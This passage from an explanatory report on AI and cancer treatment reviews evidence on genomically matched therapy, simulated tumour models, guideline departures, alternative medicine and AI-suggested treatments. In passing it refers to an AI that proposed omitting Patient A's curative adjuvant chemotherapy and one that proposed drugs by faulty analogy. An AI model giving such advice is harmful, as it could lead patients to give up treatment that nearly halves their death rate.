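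Doctors may also face two tests that disagree. Decipher, which measures the activity of 22 genes, agrees only moderately with the ArteraAI test. Efstathiou argued that such a conflict isn't necessarily an error, since the tests capture different biology. It still makes the doctor's decision harder. Two randomised trials, GUIDANCE and PREDICT-RT, are testing whether Decipher scores can safely guide lighter or heavier treatment. The ArteraAI test still needs this kind of evidence.

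### UCL's simulated breast tumours

Pedro Victori, Jasmin Fisher and their colleagues at University College London (UCL) came closer to inventing an unconventional treatment in a simulation published in Cell Reports Medicine. They modelled triple-negative breast cancer, which lacks the three receptors that most breast cancer drugs target. Ralls describes the method in detail in *Digital twins of cancer patients could help doctors find better treatments*.

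The team built the model from 191 papers rather than training it on patients. It is a map of 142 genes, proteins and cell processes, joined by 379 arrows that show which items switch others on or off. Each item can be off, low or fully on. The model predicts whether the cancer cells die and whether they keep multiplying. The researchers adjusted the map until it reproduced 160 laboratory results from 33 other papers. An oncologist can trace every step from a mutation to a prediction, which is impossible with a language model's answer.

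The researchers represented each patient by the tumour's mutations and its missing or duplicated genes. For instance, they kept a disabled BRCA1 gene at zero. They did this for 31 patients from PARTNER, simulated the treatment each had received and compared the forecast with what the surgeons found.

| Actual result at surgery | Patients | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer gone | 14 | 10 |
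| Cancer remaining | 17 | 13 |
| Total | 31 | 23 (74%) |

Forecasting "cancer remaining" for everyone would have been right for 17 of the 31 patients, or 55%. The model did better, but with so few patients its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 57% to 86%.

The researchers next looked for treatments that might have worked better. They excluded the eight patients whose outcomes the model had got wrong and studied the 13 whose resistance it had forecast correctly. For each patient, they simulated switching off every gene in the map in turn. In 12 of the 13, blocking at least one additional target improved the simulated result, and in ten the model forecast that the cancer would disappear completely. The most common target was ATM, a protein that helps repair DNA. The model forecast that blocking it would produce a complete response in seven patients.

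Healthcare Today's *UCL researchers develop tool for aggressive blood cancers* (2026) describes the 13 as the patients who did not respond fully, but there were 17 such patients. The other four are the ones the model had wrongly expected to do well. A doctor would not know beforehand which patients were among the 13, so "12 of 13" overstates how often the method would yield a lead.

No patient in the study received a drug the model suggested for them. The 74% accuracy was measured on treatments that patients had, so it does not show that the model is accurate for drugs nobody gave them. The same map could describe the effects of chemotherapy well and those of an ATM inhibitor badly. The ArteraAI researchers could compare men who had hormone treatment with men who had not, but there is no such comparison group for the UCL suggestions.

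The team also looked at the 29 target genes in a public database. Among patients with a related type of breast cancer who had received chemotherapy alone, those with mutations in these genes lived longer. This finding is prognostic, because nobody in the comparison took a drug aimed at the genes.

The map also leaves out the immune cells around the tumour, includes only mechanisms described in the 191 papers, and uses only DNA data. One tumour for which the simulation identified no additional treatment contained three distinct groups of cancer cells. Simulating each group separately revealed targets in each that the whole-tumour model had missed, and a sample taken after treatment contained a fourth group with two changes linked to resistance. A single biopsy would have given the simulation incomplete data about the tumour.

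Neither output measures harm to the patient. PARTNER's researchers had to space out olaparib and carboplatin because together they can suppress blood cell production, and adding an ATM inhibitor to chemotherapy might raise the same problem. Fisher told Healthcare Today that a clinician might reject the model's options as too toxic, but that the model might also lead them to a third option they would not otherwise have considered. Her team presents the model as an aid to existing practice. If a similar simulation proposed an ATM inhibitor for one of today's patients, the right use of the result would be to look for a trial of that drug.

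## Trials of treatment chosen by the tumour's genome

Matching a drug to a tumour's genome delayed the growth of advanced cancer in some randomised trials and made no clear difference in others. It worked best where there was already good evidence for the match in that type of cancer. Longer overall survival has been harder to show. Doctors, tumour boards and fixed rules, not AI, chose the treatments in these trials. But an AI system that proposes a drug because of a mutation relies on the same idea, so the results are relevant to its proposals.

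### Four randomised trials

The table gives median progression-free survival in months. Confidence intervals are 95%, except the one for ESCAT tiers I and II, which is 90%.

| Trial | Patients | Matched or guided treatment | Comparison | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHIVA | 195 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 0.88 (0.65 to 1.19) |
| SAFIR02-BREAST, ESCAT I or II | 115 | 9.1 | 2.8 | 0.41 (0.27 to 0.61) |
| SAFIR02-BREAST, all other alterations | 123 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 1.15 (0.76 to 1.75) |
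| CUPISCO | 436 | 6.1 | 4.4 | 0.72 (0.56 to 0.92) |
| ROME | 400 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 0.66 (0.53 to 0.82) |

*Molecularly targeted therapy based on tumour molecular profiling versus conventional therapy* (Le Tourneau, Delord and colleagues, 2015) reports the SHIVA trial, which tested off-label use directly. Eight French centres screened 741 people with metastatic cancers of any type for which standard treatment had failed. Fixed rules linked alterations in three growth pathways to 11 drugs already on sale for other uses. Of the 293 people with a match, 195 entered the randomised comparison, in which 99 received the matched drug and 96 a treatment their doctor chose, almost always chemotherapy. Severe side effects occurred in 43% of people on matched drugs and 35% of those on chemotherapy, a difference that could be due to chance. Le Tourneau and colleagues concluded that doctors should not use targeted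 drugs off-label in this way outside trials.

SAFIR02-BREAST tested whether the benefit of matched drugs depends on the evidence tier. In *Genomics to select treatment for patients with metastatic breast cancer*, Andre, Filleron and colleagues screened 1,462 people and found a targetable alteration in 646. Everyone had chemotherapy first, and only those whose cancer had not grown could continue. The researchers randomised 238 people to a matched drug or further chemotherapy. Matched drugs tripled median progression-free survival in patients with alterations in ESCAT tiers I and II, but had no measurable effect in the other patients. Across all 238 patients, the difference was not statistically significant (hazard ratio 0.77).

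Much of the benefit came from olaparib in people with inherited BRCA mutations. Excluding these patients left 66 in the top two tiers, with a hazard ratio of 0.64 and a confidence interval that included no effect. Overall survival in these tiers was about the same with matched drugs as with chemotherapy.

CUPISCO enrolled people with cancer of unknown primary, meaning that doctors had found metastases but not the organ where the cancer began. ESMO's *Comprehensive Genomic Profiling with Molecularly-Guided Therapy Results in Longer PFS* (2024) reports that after three cycles of platinum chemotherapy had brought the disease under control, 326 people switched to genome-guided treatment and 110 continued chemotherapy.

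The overall result mostly reflects adding the immunotherapy drug atezolizumab to chemotherapy, rather than matching treatment to the tumour's genome. Patients in the guided group who had no usable target received this combination (*Cancer of Unknown Primary*, The ASCO Post), and they made up more than two-thirds of the group (Targeted Oncology, 2024). Among patients with a usable target, median progression-free survival was 8.1 months with guided treatment and 4.7 months with chemotherapy (hazard ratio 0.65, interval 0.42 to 0.99).

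*Molecularly guided therapy may improve outcomes in patients with unfavourable cancer* (Pan, 2026) reports corresponding medians of 8.2 and 5.5 months after a median follow-up of 37 months. In the first analysis, median survival was 14.7 months in the guided group and 11.0 months in the other group. The hazard ratio for death was 0.82, which Foundation Medicine's *Research Spotlight* describes as not significant and based on immature data. Roche, which funded the trial, sells atezolizumab and owns Foundation Medicine, which makes the genetic tests.

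The ROME trial came closest to testing a molecular tumour board. According to *Genomically matched therapy in advanced solid tumors* (2025), doctors at 40 Italian centres screened 1,794 people with metastatic cancer who had already received one or two lines of treatment. The board discussed the 897 whose tumours had a potentially treatable alteration and turned down 472. Its reasons included a second alteration that predicted resistance, an earlier study in which the drug had failed in that cancer, and a lack of suitable drugs in the trial. Another 25 people became too ill. The remaining 400 received either the treatment the board recommended or standard care.

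Tumours shrank in 35 of 200 people on tailored treatment and 20 of 200 on standard care. Tailored treatment extended median progression-free survival by less than a month, but 22.0% of people on it were alive without progression at one year, compared with 8.3% of those on standard care. Median overall survival was 9.1 months with tailored treatment and 7.9 months with standard care, which is compatible with no difference.

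Immunotherapy accounts for most of the extra responses. The published subgroup figures imply that among people whose tumours had a high number of mutations or a marker of faulty mismatch repair, 22 of 77 (29%) responded to tailored treatment and 10 of 76 (13%) to standard care. Among everyone else, 13 of 123 (11%) responded to tailored treatment and 10 of 124 (8%) to standard care. Even so, for the 58 people in this second group with HER2 alterations, median progression-free survival was 4.6 months with tailored treatment and 2.6 months without it. These exploratory comparisons in small groups suggest where the benefit lies but do not establish it.

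### Why the results differ

The quality of the match is the best-supported explanation, because SAFIR02-BREAST compared strong and weak matches within a single trial. Many of SHIVA's matches were weak. *Bioinformatics for precision medicine in oncology* explains that some of SHIVA's matching rules had clinical support, such as giving HER2-blocking drugs for tumours with extra copies of the HER2 gene. Others relied on laboratory work, such as pairing PIK3CA mutations with drugs that block mTOR, a protein further along the same pathway.

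SHIVA's result also depended on the drugs used. About 80% of patients in its matched group received a hormonal drug or a PI3K-pathway drug on its own, according to *Clinical trial design in the era of precision medicine*. A weak drug can fail even when the target is right, so SHIVA shows only that those drugs, given under those rules, did not help overall, not that matching never works.

Drug combinations may explain part of the gap. SHIVA's options included the BRAF inhibitor vemurafenib alone, whereas ROME's board paired it with the MEK inhibitor cobimetinib. But only nine people in ROME received that pair, and two of them responded. None of the four trials randomised patients between one matched drug and several, so the value of combinations remains uncertain.

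Crossover can't explain SHIVA's result for progression-free survival, because patients switched treatments only after their cancer had grown, but it can hide a difference in overall survival. In ROME, more than half of the control group later received tailored treatment, which may have narrowed the difference in overall survival. That difference might have been small anyway, given how little tailored treatment delayed progression for most patients.

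The timing of treatment also varied. SHIVA's patients had run out of standard options. Those in SAFIR02-BREAST and CUPISCO had cancers that chemotherapy was controlling, so they had more time to benefit. ROME's investigators used recent biopsies in most cases, along with blood tests. The AACR (2025), an American cancer research association, reports that the benefit was greater when tissue and blood showed the same alteration.

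All four trials enrolled people with advanced disease, so they provide no evidence that a matched drug can replace adjuvant chemotherapy, as the AI proposed for Patient A.

### What single-arm programmes add

In a single-arm trial, everyone receives the matched drug. Researchers usually count responses, because advanced solid tumours rarely shrink without treatment. This design can identify promising and ineffective pairings of drug and alteration, but it can't show whether patients would have done better on something else.

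NCI-MATCH, run by the American National Cancer Institute, was one of the largest of these trials. *The NCI-MATCH trial* (O'Dwyer, Gray and colleagues, 2023) reports that investigators tested nearly 6,000 people's tumours and opened 38 sub-studies, each pairing one kind of alteration with one treatment. Specialists had selected all of the first 27 pairings as plausible, and seven reached their target for responses. Dabrafenib and trametinib shrank tumours in 38% of the analysed patients who had the BRAF V600E mutation, a group that excluded colorectal cancer. Taselisib, a drug for PIK3CA mutations, produced no responses.

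TAPUR, run by the American Society of Clinical Oncology, and DRUP, in the Netherlands, are trials that give patients approved drugs off-label and record what happens. DRUP's investigators group patients by cancer type, genetic alteration and drug, then treat eight people in each group and stop if none benefits. Otherwise they expand the group to 24 and consider the drug worth further study if at least five of them benefit. Van der Velden, Hoes and colleagues (2019) reported benefit in 34% of the first 215 patients. Like a disease control rate, that figure includes patients whose cancer only stayed stable, provided it did so for at least 16 weeks.

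Negative results from these programmes are useful because doctors seldom publish off-label attempts that fail. In TAPUR, investigators gave palbociclib to patients with pancreatic or bile-duct cancer and CDKN2A alterations, and closed both groups early for lack of activity. The match had looked sound because CDKN2A normally restrains the proteins that palbociclib blocks.

I-PREDICT tested combinations designed for each patient. Sicklick, Kato and colleagues (2019) gave personalised treatment to 49% of the 149 people who had consented. They rated each treatment with a matching score:

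matching score = number of alterations the treatment targets / number of damaging alterations found

If Patient B's report listed four damaging alterations and olaparib targeted one of them, the score would be 25%. Patients with scores above 50% had longer progression-free and overall survival than those with lower scores.

This does not show that adding drugs to raise the score prolongs life. A tumour with one alteration can reach a score of 100% with a single drug, while a tumour with eight needs several, and tumours with fewer alterations may be less aggressive. Fitter patients can also tolerate more drugs. The score weights every alteration equally, although some contribute little to the cancer's growth.

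Kato (2020) describes a molecular tumour board that planned individual combinations in the same way and left each patient's physician to decide whether to use them. Patients who received the board's regimen did better than those whose physicians chose another. But physicians may have avoided the combinations in their sickest patients, which would produce the same pattern.

### From sequencing to response

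Most people who have their tumours sequenced never receive a matched drug. MOSCATO-01, a French single-arm trial in hard-to-treat advanced cancers, shows the stages at which patients drop out. Most of the counts below come from *Role of the Molecular Tumor Board for the Personalized Treatment of Patients*, and the number of responses is from the trial report by Massard, Michiels and colleagues (2017).

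| Step | Patients | Share of those enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled | 948 | 100% |
| Had a usable test result | 843 | 89% |
| Had an alteration that a drug might target | 411 | 43% |
| Received a matched drug | 199 | 21% |
| Went at least 1.3 times as long without progression as on their previous treatment | 63 | 7% |
| Had a tumour response | 22 | 2% |

The 2% figure applies to someone deciding whether to have the test. About 11% is a better guide for a patient who has a matching alteration and can start the drug, because 22 of the 194 treated patients with response data responded. An AI answer that quotes only the 11% would make sequencing look more useful than it is, but the 2% alone would be too pessimistic for someone like B, who already has a match. Both figures combine strong and weak matches, and some drugs have improved since the trial.

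### Misleading comparisons

#### Matched and unmatched patients

Many studies compare patients who received matched drugs with patients who did not, without randomising them. Matched patients may be fitter, live nearer a major centre or have slower-growing cancers. The genomic alteration may also be prognostic.

Oncology News' *Genomic therapy matching associated with improved survival* describes a recent study of 3,383 people with advanced cancer in an Australian programme called MoST. Those whose matched treatment was supported by clinical trials lived a median of 21.2 months, compared with 12.8 months for those on unmatched treatment. Patients had no measurable benefit when the match was investigational or based on another cancer. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Australian study finds genomic therapy matching improves survival* (2026) reports that the risk of death was about 40% lower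 in the group with trial-supported matches after statistical adjustment.

Weakly matched patients also had to be well enough to start a new drug, so if fitness alone explained the gap, they should have lived longer too. This difference between strong and weak matches makes the result more credible. It does not prove that matching caused the gap, because strong matches are more common in certain cancers, and those cancers may have a better outlook.

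#### Surviving long enough for treatment

Sequencing a tumour, discussing the results at a tumour board and obtaining the drug can take weeks or months. Patients who die in that time count as untreated, so the treated group appears to survive longer even if the drug is useless. Methodologists call this immortal time bias.

Suppose that 100 people have a matching alteration. Twenty die after an average of two months, before the drug is available. The other 80 live for 12 months on average, and 40 of them take the drug, which has no effect, so the treated patients also average 12 months. The 60 untreated patients average only 8.7 months because they include the 20 early deaths, so the drug appears to add more than three months of life.

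Real programmes lose patients in this way. *Broad versus limited gene panels to guide treatment* (2025) reported that 51 people started a matched treatment and 89 did not, often because they died early. Researchers can reduce the bias by comparing only people who are still alive at a fixed time, such as three months after the test. Randomisation avoids it if researchers analyse everyone in the group they were assigned to, as in ROME, where the main analysis included the 17 people who never started their tailored treatment.

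#### Patients as their own controls

Some studies divide a patient's progression-free survival on the matched drug by their progression-free survival on the previous treatment. MOSCATO-01 counted a ratio above 1.3 as benefit. The reasoning is that each line of treatment usually works for less time than the one before, so a 30% improvement should be a sign that the drug works.

But progression times vary widely by chance. Suppose two treatments are equally good, the risk of progression stays constant over time, and a patient's result on one treatment doesn't help predict the result on the other. The chance that the second lasts more than 1.3 times as long as the first is 1 / (1 + 1.3), or 43%. Even if the second typically lasts half as long, the chance is 1 / (1 + 2.6), or 28%.

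Belin, Kamal and colleagues (2017), in *Randomized phase II trial comparing molecularly targeted therapy*, studied the SHIVA patients who switched groups after their cancer grew. Among the 70 who moved from their doctor's choice to a matched drug, 37% had a ratio above 1.3 in favour of the matched drug. In an uncontrolled study, that might have looked like success, but SHIVA's randomised comparison had found no clear advantage for matched drugs. Among the 25 who took the matched drug first, the ratio favoured it in 61%, as would be expected if earlier treatments tend to last longer.

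### Trials of AI-selected treatment

A direct test would randomise patients to treatment chosen with or without an AI system, then compare survival, side effects and quality of life. Three prospective studies come close in different ways, but none randomised patients between an AI's choice of drug and a doctor's.

In SHIELD-RT, Hong, Eclov and colleagues (2020) used a machine-learning model to identify people at high risk of needing emergency care during radiotherapy. They randomised 311 high-risk courses of treatment to either one or two clinical reviews a week. Emergency visits or admissions occurred in 22.3% of courses with weekly reviews and 12.3% of those with twice-weekly reviews. The model helped decide whom to monitor more closely, and the cancer treatment stayed the same.

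CURATE.AI, developed in Singapore, suggests a patient's next dose based on how a tumour marker changed with earlier doses. Blasiak and colleagues (2025) tested it in ten people on capecitabine-based chemotherapy, and doctors accepted nearly all its suggestions. This shows that clinicians can use the system, but a trial of ten patients with no control group can't show that it improves outcomes.

EXALT came closer to selecting drugs. Kornauth, Pemovska and colleagues (2022) tested many drugs on cells from people with advanced blood cancers, using automated microscopy and image-analysis software to see which drugs killed the cancer cells. Of the 56 people whose treatment was guided by the results, 54% had a progression-free survival ratio above 1.3. This was higher than SHIVA's 37%, but the cancers differed and the ratio has the weaknesses described above. The group designed a randomised follow-up,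 EXALT-2, to compare this method with genomic profiling and the physician's choice.

Researchers are also applying AI to completed trials. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reported in April on a project to search data from the ROME trial for groups of patients who might benefit from particular treatments. Any patterns it finds will need testing in new patients, because searching many subgroups within a trial of 400 people will turn up some differences by chance.

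#### What carries over from human-selected matching

A drug's effect does not depend on who suggested it, so if an AI proposes a tier I match and the oncologist confirms the alteration, cancer type and stage, the trials of that drug support the proposal as much as they would a colleague's. If the match is weak, the disappointing results from SHIVA and the lower tiers of SAFIR02-BREAST are more relevant.

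The success of one selection process does not easily carry over to another. ROME's result applies to patients who had passed the board's review, and the board turned down more than half of those it discussed. An AI that only linked each alteration to a drug would recommend treatment for many of the people the board rejected, and nobody knows how they would fare. Finding more matches could also make the average result worse. In SAFIR02-BREAST, the hazard ratio was 0.41 for strong matches but 0.77 across all patients.

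An AI might also choose better than a board, for example by finding a relevant trial the specialists had missed. ROME's investigators expect such tools to help boards weigh several alterations at once, under human oversight, but their trial did not test this.

SAFIR02-BREAST gives some support for treating Patient B with olaparib. Among people with inherited BRCA2 mutations, the hazard ratio with olaparib was 0.37. The researchers could analyse tumours from 31 patients on olaparib for missing gene copies. Patients whose tumours had lost the healthy copy of BRCA1 or BRCA2, as B's has, progressed at about a third of the rate of the others. But the trial's patients had breast cancer that had not grown during chemotherapy, whereas B has bile-duct cancer that grew on oxaliplatin. MoST found no survival gain when drugs were matched to tumours on evidence from other cancers, although its figures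 combined many drugs and alterations and so are weak evidence about olaparib in particular. If a programme like TAPUR or DRUP has a suitable group open, B could receive olaparib there, and the result would help doctors advise the next patient with the same alteration.

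## Outcomes of other departures from guidelines

Most departures from guidelines are unrelated to the tumour's genome. Some patients are too frail for the recommended treatment, others refuse it, and sometimes a hospital fails to arrange it. Patients whose treatment departs from guidelines tend to die sooner than patients whose treatment follows them. This is partly because the sickest patients are the least likely to receive the full treatment, so the raw figures probably overstate the harm of departing from guidelines.

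### Guideline adherence and survival

Ricci-Cabello, Vásquez-Mejía and colleagues (2020) pooled observational studies from European Union countries in *Adherence to breast cancer guidelines is associated with better survival outcomes*. *Clinical Practice Guidelines Adherence and the Impact on Health Outcomes in Oncology*, a review of many cancers, includes studies of stage III colon cancer, which Patient A had, and bile-duct cancer, which Patient B has. *Adherence to Clinical Practice Guidelines and Colorectal Cancer Survival* followed 1,050 people in two Spanish regions for five years. Care counted as adherent if it met at least 75% of nine quality indicators.

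*Enhancing ovarian cancer care* summarises a study in which women with ovarian cancer who did not receive the treatment NCCN advised died at 1.4 times the rate of those who did. The table inverts that figure so that every ratio below 1 favours following the guideline.

| Cancer | Outcome | Ratio with guideline treatment | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | Death | 0.67 | 0.59 to 0.76 |
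| Breast | Recurrence or death | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.82 |
| Colon, stage III | Recurrence or death | 0.42 | 0.29 to 0.62 |
| Colorectal, all stages | Excess deaths | 0.35 | 0.28 to 0.45 |
| Ovarian | Death | 0.71 | 0.69 to 0.74 |
| Bile duct | Death | 0.86 | 0.78 to 0.95 |

A narrow confidence interval can make a result look more certain than it is. In the review of many cancers, a study of 52,450 people with early pancreatic cancer found a hazard ratio of 0.53, with an interval of 0.52 to 0.54. With so many patients, chance is an unlikely explanation, but the two groups could still have differed in health before treatment began.

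The Spanish results are slight evidence that they did. Patients whose doctors ordered additional imaging had an excess risk of death 0.58 times that of the other patients. Better imaging can improve the choice of treatment, but doctors also order fewer scans for people who are already dying.

In the Spanish study, adjuvant chemotherapy for stage III colon cancer was associated with 0.33 times the excess risk (interval 0.16 to 0.70). Randomised trials found a smaller effect. Moertel, Fleming and colleagues (1990) found that fluorouracil with levamisole, an older companion drug, cut the death rate by about a third compared with surgery alone. The later MOSAIC trial found that adding oxaliplatin to fluorouracil cut it by about another fifth. Multiplying these effects gives a rough combined ratio of 0.54 (0.67 × 0.80). The Spanish interval includes that value, so the studies don't conflict, but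 a gap like this would also arise if healthier patients were more likely to get chemotherapy. Even at 0.54, the chemotherapy that the AI proposed to omit for Patient A nearly halves the death rate.

### How frailty distorts the comparison

Confounding by indication is the distortion that arises when the reasons for choosing a treatment also affect the outcome. Suppose a guideline recommends a treatment that has no effect. Of 1,000 patients, 800 are fit and 200 are frail. Within five years, 20% of the fit patients and 60% of the frail ones die, whatever treatment they have. Doctors follow the guideline for 90% of the fit patients but only 30% of the frail ones.

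| Patients | Deaths with guideline treatment | Deaths with a departure |
|---|---|---|
| Fit | 144 of 720 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Frail | 36 of 60 (60%) | 84 of 140 (60%) |
| All | 180 of 780 (23%) | 100 of 220 (45%) |

Departing from the guideline can appear to double the risk of death even when the treatment makes no difference to anyone. The apparent increase disappears when researchers compare patients who were equally fit or frail. This requires knowing who was frail, but cancer registries usually record age, stage and other diagnoses, and seldom how well a patient could walk or manage at home.

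The bias can also make a departure from guidelines look better than it is if doctors offer it only to their fittest patients, as may have happened in the non-randomised studies of genomic matching.

### Justified and unexplained departures

Adherence studies usually count every departure the same way, whatever the reason. Erickson and colleagues (2014), summarised in *Enhancing ovarian cancer care*, looked for the reasons in medical records at the University of Alabama, where 78.5% of women with ovarian cancer received care that followed NCCN guidelines. All the women had seen a gynaecological cancer specialist, so lack of expertise was an unlikely explanation for the departures. The most common reason was another illness (comorbidity). A departure may be the best care available for a woman whose heart disease rules out major surgery.

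Bickell, LePar and colleagues (2007), in *Lost Opportunities*, asked New York surgeons why women with early breast cancer had missed a recommended treatment after surgery. In about a third of cases the surgeon had not advised the treatment, and in another third the woman had refused it. In the rest, the surgeon had advised it and the woman had not refused, but she never received it. Because nobody chose these last departures, they are the clearest failures of care.

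In *Guideline- Versus Non-Guideline-Based Neoadjuvant Management of Clinical T4 Rectal Cancer*, three-year survival did not differ significantly between patients whose treatment before surgery followed the guidelines and those whose treatment did not. The departures may have been harmless, doctors may have chosen suitable patients for them, or the study may have been too small to detect a difference. The odds of receiving guideline treatment were about 4.7 times as high for patients classed as positively compliant as for those classed as passively compliant.

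A clinician can apply the same distinction to an AI's proposal. If an AI recommends omitting oxaliplatin because the patient already has severe nerve damage, a colleague can check that reason. The proposal to omit Patient A's chemotherapy has no such reason, since A is fit, has no contraindication and has not refused it.

### Refusing standard treatment for alternative medicine

When asked for something better than chemotherapy, chatbots sometimes list alternative therapies, as described earlier. In *Use of Alternative Medicine for Cancer and Its Impact on Survival*, Johnson, Park and colleagues (2018) identified 281 people in the National Cancer Database, a large American registry, who had chosen alternative medicine as their only initial treatment. These people had breast, prostate, lung or colorectal cancer that had not spread to distant organs. The researchers matched them with 560 similar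 patients who had standard treatment.

After five years, 54.7% of the alternative medicine group and 78.3% of the standard treatment group were alive. The hazard ratio for death with alternative medicine was 2.50 overall (confidence interval 1.88 to 3.27), 5.68 for breast cancer, 4.57 for colorectal cancer and 2.17 for lung cancer. Survival did not clearly differ for prostate cancer, which often grows too slowly for a difference to appear within five years.

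Frailty is a poor explanation for this result, because people who chose alternative medicine tended to have higher incomes and fewer other illnesses. However, the study was not randomised, its colorectal estimate is very imprecise, and the registry did not record which remedies people used. The study also covered only initial treatment. Some people may have had standard treatment later, which would make the measured harm smaller than the harm of refusing it altogether.

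*Complementary Medicine, Refusal of Conventional Cancer Therapy, and Survival*, another study by the same team, compared 258 people who combined unproven remedies with at least some standard treatment and 1,032 matched patients who had standard treatment alone. The first group died at 2.08 times the rate of the second and more often refused chemotherapy (34% versus 3%) and radiotherapy (53% versus 2%). Once the researchers accounted for refusal and delay of treatment, the hazard ratio fell to 1.39, and its confidence interval included 1 (no difference). Most of the harm therefore seems to come from refusing or delaying standard treatment rather than from the remedies.

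Ayoade, Caturegli and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Complementary and Alternative Medicine in the Management of Breast Cancer*, found a similar pattern among 2,157,219 women. Those who combined the two approaches had higher mortality and were less likely to receive radiotherapy or hormone treatment. But all three studies rely on the same registry, which uses one code for unproven treatments given by people without medical training. Jeitler and Cramer (2026), in *When “CAM” is not CAM*, question whether analyses of this database measure complementary medicine as the term is usually understood. The results are a strong reason not to replace curative treatment, but clinicians can infer little from them about a patient who completes chemotherapy and has acupuncture for nausea.

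### High-dose chemotherapy for breast cancer

Departures that specialists find convincing can also harm patients. In the 1980s, laboratory work suggested that higher doses of chemotherapy would kill more breast cancer cells. Very high doses also destroy the bone marrow, which makes blood cells, so doctors removed some of a woman's marrow or blood stem cells, gave her several times the usual dose and then returned the cells.

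Early results looked excellent. Peters, Ross and colleagues (1993) treated 85 women whose cancer had reached ten or more lymph nodes, and about 72% were free of recurrence after two and a half years, compared with 38% to 52% in earlier groups of women on ordinary chemotherapy. More than 30,000 women had the treatment before trials showed whether it worked, according to *False Hope* (2007), a history of the episode by Rettig, Jacobson and colleagues. Because women could get it outside trials, many had little reason to accept random assignment, and the trials recruited slowly.

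The early comparisons had favoured the transplant because only fit women could have one. Rahman and colleagues (1997) examined 1,581 women with metastatic breast cancer who had received ordinary chemotherapy. Those who would have qualified for high-dose treatment lived a median of 30 months, compared with 17 months for the others. Differences in fitness and disease accounted for this gap, which doctors could easily have credited to a transplant.

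Stadtmauer, O'Neill and colleagues (2000) randomised 199 women whose metastatic cancer had responded to initial chemotherapy. Three years later, 32% of those assigned to a transplant were alive, compared with 38% of those assigned to continued ordinary chemotherapy. One South African trial had reported a large benefit, but auditors found its results were fraudulent.

Berry, Ueno and colleagues (2011) combined 15 trials of high-dose chemotherapy with stem-cell transplant after breast cancer surgery, with 6,210 women in total. The treatment modestly delayed recurrence (hazard ratio 0.87) but did not demonstrably improve survival (hazard ratio for death 0.94, with a confidence interval that included no effect). Women had endured weeks of severe illness, and some had died of the treatment. A language model trained on the papers of 1993 could have produced a fluent, well-referenced argument for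 the transplant.

### Immunotherapy in place of surgery for rectal cancer

Standard treatment for locally advanced rectal cancer combines chemotherapy, radiotherapy and surgery. It cures many people but can leave them infertile, incontinent or with a permanent stoma, an opening in the abdomen through which stool leaves the body. In 5% to 10% of cases, the tumour lacks working mismatch repair, so mutations build up and make the cancer easier for the immune system to recognise.

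In *PD-1 Blockade in Mismatch Repair–Deficient, Locally Advanced Rectal Cancer*, Cercek, Lumish and colleagues (2022) gave patients with this cancer six months of dostarlimab, which blocks PD-1, a protein that restrains immune cells. They had good reason to expect a response because of KEYNOTE-177, a randomised trial in metastatic colorectal cancer with the same deficiency. In that trial, median progression-free survival was 16.5 months with a similar drug and 8.2 months with chemotherapy.

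Under the trial protocol, anyone with tumour remaining after six months was to have the standard treatment of chemotherapy with radiotherapy, then surgery if necessary. Only patients with no sign of cancer on examination, endoscopy and scans could skip this, and doctors kept monitoring them with the same tests. The tumour disappeared in all of the first 12 patients to complete treatment, and none had a severe side effect.

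In a later report by Cercek, Foote and colleagues (2025), all 49 patients who had completed treatment had no detectable tumour and chose to avoid surgery. By then, 37 had remained clear for a year. Long-term results are still needed, since some recurrences come late. Immunotherapy departed from the guidelines when it was first tried in these patients, but NCCN now lists it as an option.

Like the early transplant studies, the trial had no control group, but its result was much easier to interpret. Locally advanced rectal tumours almost never disappear without treatment, so the selection of fit patients can't explain why all 49 disappeared. Survival after breast cancer varies widely from woman to woman, so the choice of patients made a large difference to the results of the transplant studies.

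The result does not apply to Patient A, whose tumour has intact mismatch repair. An AI that proposed dostarlimab for Patient A by analogy would make the same kind of error as the AI that proposed encorafenib.

### Joseph Coates's treatment for POEMS syndrome

Morgan's *Doctors told him he was going to die* describes Joseph Coates, a 37-year-old from Washington state who was barely conscious when doctors told him that the only decision left was whether to die at home or in hospital. He had POEMS syndrome, a rare blood disorder that damages nerves and other organs. Abnormal plasma cells cause both POEMS syndrome and myeloma, and doctors often treat POEMS syndrome with myeloma drugs.

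Coates's girlfriend contacted David Fajgenbaum, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania whom the couple had met at a conference on rare diseases. Fajgenbaum suggested a combination of chemotherapy, immunotherapy and steroids. According to Penn Medicine's *Doctors Told Him He Was Going to Die*, the combination came from an AI model trained to find new uses for existing drugs. Coates improved enough to have a stem cell transplant, and he is now in remission.

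The AI proposed the combination, a specialist in drug repurposing passed it on, and Coates's own doctors gave it. The transplant is an established treatment for POEMS syndrome, and Penn Medicine's *From No Hope to a Life Saved by Artificial Intelligence* says it helped bring about the remission. The drugs most likely helped by making him well enough for the standard treatment he had been too ill to have. That may well have saved his life, and he recovered from such a poor state that it is hard to believe the drugs did nothing.

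His case does not show that the AI was necessary, because a doctor experienced with POEMS syndrome might have suggested something similar. All three types of treatment are familiar in myeloma. The case also does not show how often the model's suggestions work, which would require the results for everyone who tried one. Penn Medicine employs Fajgenbaum and has an interest in publicising his success.

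### Rosie's personalised vaccine

Rosie was a rescue dog in Sydney with mast cell cancer, a common skin cancer in dogs. After surgery and chemotherapy failed, her owner, the AI consultant Paul Conyngham, asked ChatGPT what else he could try. The Decoder's *AI consultant uses ChatGPT, AlphaFold, and Grok to find a possible treatment* reports that ChatGPT recommended sequencing the DNA of the tumour and of Rosie's healthy tissue, which cost $3,000. Conyngham then used AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, to model c-KIT, a protein that drives this cancer. According to POZ, a health magazine, he found a drug that might block the protein, but the manufacturer would not supply it for a dog.

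Conyngham turned to a vaccine made of mRNA, the molecule that carries instructions for making proteins, meant to teach Rosie's immune system to recognise proteins found only on her tumour. A cancer researcher explains in Information Age that Conyngham asked a chatbot how scientists get from a list of mutations to targets for such a vaccine. Conyngham says that another AI model, Grok, produced the final design. According to Fortune (2026), scientists at the University of New South Wales did the sequencing, then made the vaccine in less than two months.

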